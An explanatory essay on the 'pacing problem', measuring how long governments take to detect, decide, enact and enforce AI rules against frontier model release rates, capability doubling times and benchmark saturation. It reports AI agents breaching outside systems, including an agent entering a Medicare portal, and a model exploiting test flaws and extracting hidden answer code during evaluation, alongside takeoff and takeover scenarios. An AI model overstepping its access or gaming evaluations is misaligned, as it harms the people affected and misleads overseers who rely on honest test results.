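# How Long Institutions Take to Respond to AI, Compared with How Fast AI Capabilities Change

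## What would it mean for institutions to respond in time?

Governments deal with artificial intelligence (AI) through the same kinds of institutions they use for food, aircraft and banks. Legislatures pass statutes, agencies and standards bodies fill in the technical detail, courts settle disputes, and diplomats negotiate treaties. Much of this work takes years, and AI changes faster than that, especially at the frontier. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, summarise research and answer medical questions. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, when a competitor releases a better one, so a rule about frontier models applies to a shifting set of products.

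Scholars of law and technology use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes this problem in AI, where the best systems improve significantly from month to month while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Its example is the training-compute threshold, which some current rules use to assign extra duties to models based on how much computing power went into training them. Developers have since found that they can also make a model more capable by letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer, which a training threshold does not count.

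The example shows how a measure can lose its usefulness while it is still fairly new. But comparing the speed of monthly gains with that of multi-year laws can't settle whether any particular response would come too late, because that requires knowing two durations.

### Response time and response window

Response time (R) is the time from the first detectable sign of a problem until a binding measure is enforced. The response window (W) is the time from a usable warning until the last point at which a response can still prevent the harm. If R and W start at the same moment, an institution responds in time only if R is shorter than W.

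Suppose evaluators find in January that a new model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, and its developer plans to publish the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone could then download and run) in September. Nobody can recall weights after publication, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so W is eight months for a rule meant to stop it. A statute that takes three years would come more than two years too late, while an order that takes six weeks would be in time. The statute might still be in time for the next model, or for a slower harm from the same one. W therefore depends on the particular harm and the particular measure, and there is no single window for "AI".

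In practice the clocks often start apart. The first sign may sit in a technical paper for a year before anyone with authority has a warning they can use. Write $t_0$ for the first sign, $t_1$ for the usable warning, $t_2$ for enforcement and $t_3$ for the moment when it is too late. Then $R = t_2 - t_0$ and $W = t_3 - t_1$. What matters is that $t_2$ comes before $t_3$, which works out as

$$R < W + (t_1 - t_0).$$

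The last term is the head start an institution can get by beginning work when the early sign appears. If the first sign is already a usable warning, this term is zero and the simple test is exact.

R is easier to estimate than W. Past cases provide dates for measuring R, but W is mostly a forecast, since the end of a window tends to become obvious only after it has passed. A warning shot is an incident serious enough to reveal a danger but not so serious that recovery is impossible. It helps because it can turn a disputed sign into a usable warning while some of the window remains. If no usable warning comes before the harm, W is zero and only measures already in place can help.

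R ends when a duty in a law becomes applicable, meaning that people must comply with it. The law enters into force when it legally exists, which can be earlier, so measuring R only to that date would understate it, sometimes by years. The European Union's AI Act, for example, entered into force in August 2024, but its duties become applicable in stages.

### Where the pacing problem comes from

The idea goes back to *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by the British scholar David Collingridge, which describes a "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, control has become "costly and slow", a phrase from the book quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

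*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, distinguishes two causes of the dilemma. At first, a technology's effects are hard to know because it keeps changing, and they show only after people have built it into products, deployed it at scale and adjusted their behaviour around it. Later, the technology is hard to control because companies, workers and customers have interests in keeping things as they are. Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power, large sources of air and water pollution, and the history of the car.

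Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem. That seems wrong, or at least it loses a distinction. A parliament able to pass a law overnight would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it would lack the knowledge it needed at the early stage. In terms of the test, the pacing problem in its usual form is about R, while Collingridge's argument is about W, since usable warning comes late and entrenchment then makes the remaining window hard to use.

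The best-known statement of that usual form is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), by the legal scholar Gary Marchant. Marchant argued that technology is accelerating while legal oversight is if anything slowing down, because legislation is often gridlocked, court proceedings are slow, and regulation has "ossified". Ossification means that agencies must produce so much supporting analysis for each new rule that they write fewer rules or write them later. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

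One of Marchant's cases is the Delaney Clause, a 1958 amendment to US food law that banned any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Legislators thought carcinogens were rare, but scientists soon came to suspect that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, courts ruled that only Congress could change the rule, and Congress did so in 1996. The case is a good example of law failing to follow science, but it is weaker evidence of a general slowdown in rulemaking. Researchers still dispute how much rulemaking has slowed and why.

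In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses objects that the metaphor of a race treats law and technology as two things at measurable stages of progress, without anyone having explained why that makes sense. Most inventions, such as the electric can opener, need no new law, and existing law already covers much new conduct. Bennett Moses's earlier article *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* gives the example of murder, which remains murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device.

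What technological change does produce, on this account, is legal problems of four kinds:

- **A need for special laws.** New conduct may call for a ban, a limit or a subsidy. Railways in the nineteenth century endangered workers and concentrated economic power, and in vitro fertilisation raised both ethical and medical worries.
- **Uncertainty.** Nobody is sure how an existing rule applies. Lawyers once had to ask whether data stored in a computer counted as "writing" under statutes that required written documents.
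- **Poor fit.** A rule written before the technology existed covers conduct that it should leave alone, or leaves out conduct that it should cover.
- **Obsolescence.** The premise that justified a rule no longer holds.

The classification matters for R because the four kinds call for different institutions. A court ruling or official guidance may clear up uncertainty, while a need for special laws usually requires a legislature to pass a new statute. "The law is behind on AI" could refer to any of the four, and how long the response takes depends on which one.

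The EU's AI Act fell behind the technology before it was adopted. Tekla Emborg's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) recounts that the European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not define general-purpose AI and addressed only systems built for specific purposes. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, negotiators spent the last weeks of the 2023 talks fighting over whether and how to cover general-purpose models. Emborg notes two remedies that are possible in principle, faster oversight and slower technology, and regrets that policymakers dismiss the second so readily.

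Lag alone, though, is not failure. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. Regulation trailed the harm for years, then largely caught up. The article counts this as a success, provided that the environment did not suffer a sudden collapse or an irreversible change in the meantime. R was long, but still shorter than W. The article also lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the kinds of risk that societies have found hardest to manage, a description that fits general-purpose AI rather well.

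### How short could the window be?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom offered the most widely used scale for the speed of a "takeoff", the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The categories are based on how much time people would have to deliberate and act. In a slow takeoff, they could found new institutions and correct early mistakes. A 2020 reader's summary of *Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom on the fast case: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." Everything would then depend on preparations already made.

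Behind the classes stands a simple relation:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

The rate at which a system improves is optimization power (the effort going into making it smarter) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). If AI systems begin to supply much of that effort themselves, optimization power grows as they improve. Unless further improvement becomes harder at a similar rate, progress speeds up and any response window tied to it shrinks.

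These categories describe a hypothetical event and are not based on measurements, and takeoff is timed only from the point when machines reach human-level intelligence. Still, they show where institutional speed would matter. Nearly any legislature could respond in time to a slow takeoff, but none could respond in time to a fast one. A moderate takeoff would last months to years, which is roughly the range in which the response times of real institutions differ, so a shorter R could change the result in that case.

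Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if an intelligence explosion happens, society would have to make decisions on matters such as the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space far faster than human institutions were built to make them. Forethought expects there would then be little time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error, and concludes that much of the work would have to happen in advance.

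Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare levels of capability and control instead of lengths of time. They define a capability–control gap, $G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$, where the first term stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems and the second for society's combined capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, G widens. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed unit, that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety, and that a constant gap may already be dangerous. R and W do share a unit, since both are measured in months or years, but someone has to name the harm before estimating W.

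### Why deliberation takes time

The quickest way to shorten R is to skip steps, but those steps may be what makes a response deliberative. A response is deliberative when the institution gathers evidence before deciding, consults the people affected and others with relevant knowledge, gives public reasons for its choice, and leaves the decision open to review by someone able to change it. On consultation, Genus and Stirling cite work on responsible innovation in which "deliberative" means inviting and listening to the views of the public and a wide range of stakeholders.

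Each element takes time, and they are hard to run in parallel, because an agency must publish a proposal before people can usefully comment on it and must receive the comments before it can answer them. Evidence is the most difficult element for AI. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which information about risks emerges slowly while capabilities change quickly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) go further and call traditional deliberative processes ill-equipped for the speed and complexity of AI, but they state this as background to a tool for scoring policy texts and do not test it. They also warn that detailed rules for a young technology can lock early assumptions into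 law, which is an argument against haste.

So speed and deliberation do compete, but an institution can sometimes change the order of the steps instead of dropping them. Emborg's example is the delegated act, by which the European Commission can amend non-essential parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, do not have to approve such an act in advance, but they can object before it takes effect and can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. This saves time but is somewhat less democratically legitimate, because an act can take effect without either body voting for it.

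Collingridge gave similar advice. Genus and Stirling stress that he wanted decisions to be corrigible, meaning easy to correct once someone finds an error, and that he wanted societies to keep several technical options open. An institution that can easily undo a measure needs less evidence before adopting it and can leave some of the deliberation until afterwards. This depends on someone reviewing the measure later. Congress could have amended the Delaney Clause in any year after 1958 but took 38 years to do so.

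## Which stages make up a response, and how long does each take?

Scientists doubted the premise of the Delaney Clause long before Congress amended it, so noticing the problem can't have taken most of those 38 years. Dividing R into four stages shows how long each stage took and which institution took that time, which a single figure for R can't show.

| Stage | Starts with | Ends with | Usual cause of delay |
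|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The first detectable sign of a problem | A warning that an authority can use | Nobody is looking, or the people who know do not report it |
| Decision | The usable warning | An authority's commitment to a particular measure, such as a bill or draft rule | Disputed evidence and conflicting interests |
| Enactment | That commitment | The measure's legal existence | Procedure: consultation, amendments, votes |
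| Enforcement | The measure's legal existence | The date when people must comply and an authority can make them | Transition periods, unwritten technical rules, lack of staff and money |

In the earlier notation, detection runs from $t_0$ to $t_1$, and the other three stages fill the time from $t_1$ to $t_2$. If each stage begins when the one before it ends, then

$$R = D_{\text{detection}} + D_{\text{decision}} + D_{\text{enactment}} + D_{\text{enforcement}}.$$

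Since detection equals $t_1 - t_0$, it cancels out of the test $R < W + (t_1 - t_0)$, which becomes

$$D_{\text{decision}} + D_{\text{enactment}} + D_{\text{enforcement}} < W.$$

An institution responds in time if it can decide, enact and enforce a measure between the warning and the point of no return. If the point of no return is fixed, detecting the problem 30 days later leaves 30 fewer days for these three stages.

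### Policy lags in economics and in robotics

Economists have divided government delay in a similar way since the 1940s. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), Milton Friedman separated three lags: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to effect. He worried that a measure meant to fight a recession might take effect during the recovery and make the economy less stable. He preferred taxes and spending that adjust automatically, which largely removes the first two lags.

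Friedman's recognition lag corresponds to detection. His action lag covers both decision and enactment, which should be separated for AI because a government can choose a measure in weeks and then take years to pass it. His effect lag extends beyond enforcement, since people may obey a rule for some time before the harm declines. R stops at enforcement, so it slightly understates how long society waits for the harm to decline.

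Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes a different set of lags for embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body:

- **Observational lag** is the delay before deployments and their effects on work become reliably visible. Its indicators are how often companies report, how late the reports arrive and what share of deployments they cover.
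- **Institutional lag** runs from a verified signal to a substantive response by an institution, such as a competition review or a retraining programme.
- **Distributive lag** runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support for the people affected.

Liu's observational lag is close to detection, and the distributive lag is a special case of Friedman's effect lag. The institutional lag is harder to match to R. Liu counts a response as substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation or opens a formal regulatory review, but does not count public statements or preliminary consultations. A regulator that opened such a review after six weeks and imposed a duty after three years would therefore have an institutional lag of six weeks, while R would include the full three years.

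Durations alone can mislead, so the share of deployments covered is a useful addition. Liu points out that a sector may respond quickly to the deployments it sees and still lag badly if it sees only a few of them.

Liu also proposes triggers, thresholds that start a response once data cross them. In Liu's warehouse example, a review might begin when the operating hours of autonomous systems rise by more than 20% within a year while worker hours in the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. Liu describes these numbers as illustrative, and nobody has validated them. Like Friedman's automatic adjustment, triggers let officials make much of the decision before the signal arrives, but they only work where someone is already collecting the data.

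### Why the stages usually add up

Each stage normally needs the result of the one before. Officials must notice a problem before they can choose a remedy, someone must draft a text before a parliament can vote on it, and a rule must exist before companies can comply with it.

Some of the work can overlap, though. If a regulator recruits its inspectors during the last 90 days of a bill's passage, instead of spending 90 days on it afterwards, R falls by 90 days. R is the sum of the stages minus the time in which they overlap. Liu makes a similar point about embodied AI: reporting has to come before well-calibrated triggers, but rules on accountability and preparations for supporting workers can develop alongside reporting. Overlap risks waste, because a late change to the bill may leave the regulator with the wrong inspectors.

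News reports and political speeches often give only the time from bill to signature, which is roughly the enactment stage. For the EU's AI Act, this was about three years, from the proposal in 2021 to June 2024. But Liu notes that, after amendments in 2026, the main duties for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. That is about three and a half to four years after signature, so the usual figure leaves out more than half of the time between the proposal and these duties taking effect, as well as everything before the proposal.

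Measuring a current US bill, the American AI Security Act, from introduction to passage would also leave out time before and after. The bill would require developers to let the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer announced it on 18 September 2026 and introduced it with a Republican colleague on 10 November. A count from introduction would miss those 53 days and the months of warning before the announcement. Even if Congress passed the bill immediately, the Commerce Department would still have to write the regulations. The bill would limit each review to 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and a developer could deploy its model if the government missed the deadline.

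### How long detection takes

Three incidents from 2026 give a rough idea of detection times when an AI company holds most of the evidence. The detection time is a range where only the month of an event is known.

On 18 June, an agent built by OpenAI (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, between 44 and 74 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September. Detection, measured to the day the government was told, took 84 days. Between 10 and 40 of those days came after OpenAI knew, so better monitoring alone would not have removed the whole delay. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October, 26 days after the notification and 110 days after the intrusion. The hearing belongs to the decision stage because it gathered evidence and imposed no duties.

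Anthropic, another AI company, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached outside organisations during tests, 91 to 120 days after the earliest incident in April. A breach by Google's Gemini model in May was not publicly confirmed until September, 93 to 152 days later. Neither interval shows when the company first knew, and public confirmation can come after a private warning to officials, so these figures are less precise than the Australian one.

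All three delays lasted roughly three to five months, whereas Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed the July attack on its own systems within days, having noticed the intrusion itself. The sample is tiny and probably makes detection look faster than it is, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered.

Part of the cause is that disclosure depends heavily on the companies. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said at a panel on recent failures to contain AI agents that voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious cases and more visibility into how companies use models internally. California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a federal reporting duty was still a proposal at the start of December. *November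 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would expand incident reporting, but the bill's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

Government testing could also shorten detection. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, five large developers had agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre access to new models before the White House acted in June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had done so in 2024. But access before release doesn't oblige a company to report what a model does in the company's own tests, and the centre has few resources. *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story published by América TeVé, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British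 counterpart's. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed them within days, and the replacement left after a few months.

### From Claude Mythos Preview to Executive Order 14409

The US response to one of Anthropic's models shows all four stages. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic restricted the release to selected organisations. Its announcement was a usable warning from the start, so detection took no time if measured from the announcement, though Anthropic's staff must have seen the signs earlier.

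The decision stage was slower. An analysis on the legal website Mondaq describes months of debate and several abrupt reversals, as officials concerned about national security argued with those who opposed regulation. Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft would have required review before release. A later draft asked for up to 90 days of government access to new models, and President Trump abandoned it in May. The version he signed on 2 June was voluntary and asked for up to 30 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases.

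*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days for two main tasks. One was a classified test of cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which the NSA director would designate a model a "covered frontier model". The other was a framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the section that sets these tasks to create a mandatory licence. Agencies saved time by working on both tasks within the same 60 days rather than one after the other.

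*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) calculates that the deadline fell on 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would begin using the framework. On 3 August an official confirmed to CBS News that the White House would discuss the framework with industry the next day (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

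| Stage | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Public announcement, April | The same announcement | 0 (longer from Anthropic's first internal signs) |
| Decision | Announcement, April | Signature, 2 June | 33 to 62 |
| Enactment | Signature, 2 June | The same day | 0 |
| Enforcement | Signature, 2 June | No binding duty by 1 December | 182, still open |

Enactment added no time because an executive order needs no vote in Congress. The government therefore went from warning to signed order in about two months at most, and had a finished framework 60 days later. It moved this fast partly by dropping the mandatory review, the element most likely to need new legislation and to be challenged in court. An order is also easy to undo. In January 2025, Trump rescinded an October 2023 order that, according to the Congressional Research Service, contained tasks similar to some of those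 in this one.

The enforcement stage remained open and has no obvious end. Developers may decline to take part, and "up to 30 days" sets no minimum for those that do. The Congressional Research Service lists other possible gaps, including a threshold that covers too few models and a review too short to find the risks. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that it was expanding access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq. Until then, the company's own restriction had done more than any government measure to preserve time for a response before wider release.

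Secrecy makes the stage harder to date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered. By then, two Democratic senators had asked about industry's influence on it, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). By early November, the administration had also declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement in a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

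A separate White House accord, signed with six technology companies on 29 September, also lacks an enforcement stage. The companies agreed to have an external auditor by 31 December and a board committee review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But no agency supervises the accord and it carries no penalties, as Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains.

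Enforcement had arguably already begun. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the framework voluntary in name only. While agencies were still drafting it, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

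These events show that officials could delay a release well before the framework was ready. They used other powers and informal pressure while drafting continued, which is one way to get around a slow stage. But this did not make the framework binding. Developers still had no published rule to follow, and the public could not check whether the government was applying the same standard to every company.

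## How fast do frontier AI models change?

During the 60 days that Executive Order 14409 gave US agencies to design a testing framework, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting releases is the simplest way to measure the pace of AI, but releases vary in how much they improve capability. Trends in measured capability show the size of the improvements better, as does the time models take to go from failing a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) to nearly solving it.

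### Release intervals

OpenAI and Anthropic released these flagship models between August 2025 and November 2026. The list leaves out smaller models, versions specialised for coding, and the restricted Mythos Preview.

| OpenAI | Date | Anthropic | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 |
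| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 |
| | | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 |

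The median gap between flagship releases was 69 to 75 days at OpenAI and 50 to 56 days at Anthropic, depending on the exact days of the spring releases. Together the two companies released 17 flagships in 469 days, or one every 29 days on average. Anthropic's true pace was slightly faster, because the table omits Claude Fable 5.2, which lacks a firm release date. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) compares OpenAI's new model with it.

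Companies can also hold a model back. OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Axios and the Associated Press reported that it also paused some training in August and September. The release dates barely reflect these decisions, since GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, close to OpenAI's usual gap.

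Another measure of the pace of change is how long a model stays the best. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times from then until June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

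A new model can take the lead by a small margin, though. When Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 and 160. Epoch estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and an earlier estimate, using data to December 2025, was about 15. At either rate, the top score rises by one point in less than a month.

Epoch AI estimates all the scores in its index together, so a model's score can shift when new results arrive for other models. Epoch also acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes some models look more capable than they are. It runs its own evaluations and uses independent leaderboards to reduce the effect of selective reporting by developers, but neither fully removes the effect of optimising for benchmarks.

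All the frontier models on the index since 2023 have come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months over the same period, with gaps of between four and 14 months. A US measure that kept a capability off the market might therefore delay its arrival elsewhere by only a few months.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The model's own running time is different, because AI agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

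METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt more than a hundred tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead. It then runs each model six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

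$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is shorter, at $h \times 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$.

A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can differ greatly. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. This corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.4 in the formula, so the curve is shallow and the model sometimes completes very long tasks and sometimes fails at short ones. Which horizon matters depends on the harm. A hospital needs reliability, while an attacker who can try again may need only an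 even chance of success. Repeated attempts don't always help, though. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon.

### Doubling times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) estimated that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and found shorter doubling times for recent years. The growth column below shows each doubling time as a yearly multiple.

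| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR, full series since 2019 (January 2026) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, since 2023 (January 2026) | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, since 2024 (January 2026) | 89 days | 17 times |
| METR, November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

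The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the starting year. The 89-day figure uses the shortest period, and METR's older set of tasks gave 109 days for the same period. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, lowering recent horizons by up to 20%. That is less than half a doubling, so it changes the trend little, but it is another reason not to rely on the exact figure.

Most later estimates of the doubling time are near four months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizons, and Anthropic put it at "roughly every four months". METR published its newest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they show horizons still doubling about every 3.6 months,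 and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Epoch's index gives a similar doubling time. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, points out that a rise of about five points on the index has accompanied a doubling of METR's 80% horizon (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). At 14 to 15 points a year, a five-point rise takes 4.0 to 4.3 months. This is a weak check because the five-point rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

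Based on its own tests, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The lower figure is for 80% reliability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (units of text) per attempt, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they mark a new, faster trend. An agency planning around the November estimate would have been using an outdated figure within about three months.

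### Where the measurements stop working

In May 2026 METR added a warning that estimates of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on the task suite it had introduced in January. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes to estimate the model's ability, and the best models had begun to solve some of the hardest tasks. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from five to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three doublings above the bottom, or about a year of progress at four months per doubling.

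In June, cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard setup, and in one task it extracted hidden source code containing details of the expected answer. Its horizon therefore depended heavily on how evaluators scored such runs (METR, 2026). The November suite includes much longer tasks, but the human times for them are mostly estimates, so its results are more current but not necessarily more precise.

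Measurement also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a horizon evaluation, and its public list still had no results for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 when it was updated on 8 May. METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with ten business days of access to the model. That is enough for an early warning, but a regulator that waited for full results could easily receive them after the next release.

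### How long benchmarks stay hard

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. Within about 14 months of launch, scores on both tests rose from very low to near saturation, the point at which a test can no longer separate the best models.

| Benchmark | Date | Best score | Conditions |
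|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | Original 50 problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected set of 43 problems |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | at most 0.5% | At launch |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 24 July 2026 | 30.16% | Claude Opus 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 3 September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 3 September 2026 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness |

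The Tier 4 scores come from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* in QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet. They aren't quite comparable, because Epoch replaced the problem set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if Tier 4 had the same share of flawed problems and the best model of 2025 deserved credit for all of them, it would have scored about 47%, so the corrections can explain only part of the rise. Epoch declared the tier saturated after GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

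The case for saturation is weaker for ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's score depended on its harness, the software that gives a model tools and manages what it remembers. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI, but 62.7% with the standard one. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the test, treats the standard harness as the fair comparison between models, and by that measure the test was far from saturated in September. A rise from under 1% to 62.7% in about half a year is still very fast.

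Benchmark scores were already rising quickly in 2025. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) says that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5% to 25% since the start of that year. The three, who lead the *International AI Safety Report*, concluded that one report a year was too slow and began publishing updates in between. A regulation that names a fixed test score can also fall behind, because every new model may pass that score within a year or so, and it would then no longer help officials decide which models need attention.

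### Unreleased models and everyday work

Public releases lag behind the models companies have internally. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and found three unreleased models better than any public one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training the earliest of them in July 2026. It was still unreleased when METR published on 5 November, at least 97 days later. If a duty begins only at release, officials may lose more than three months in which the company is already using the model.

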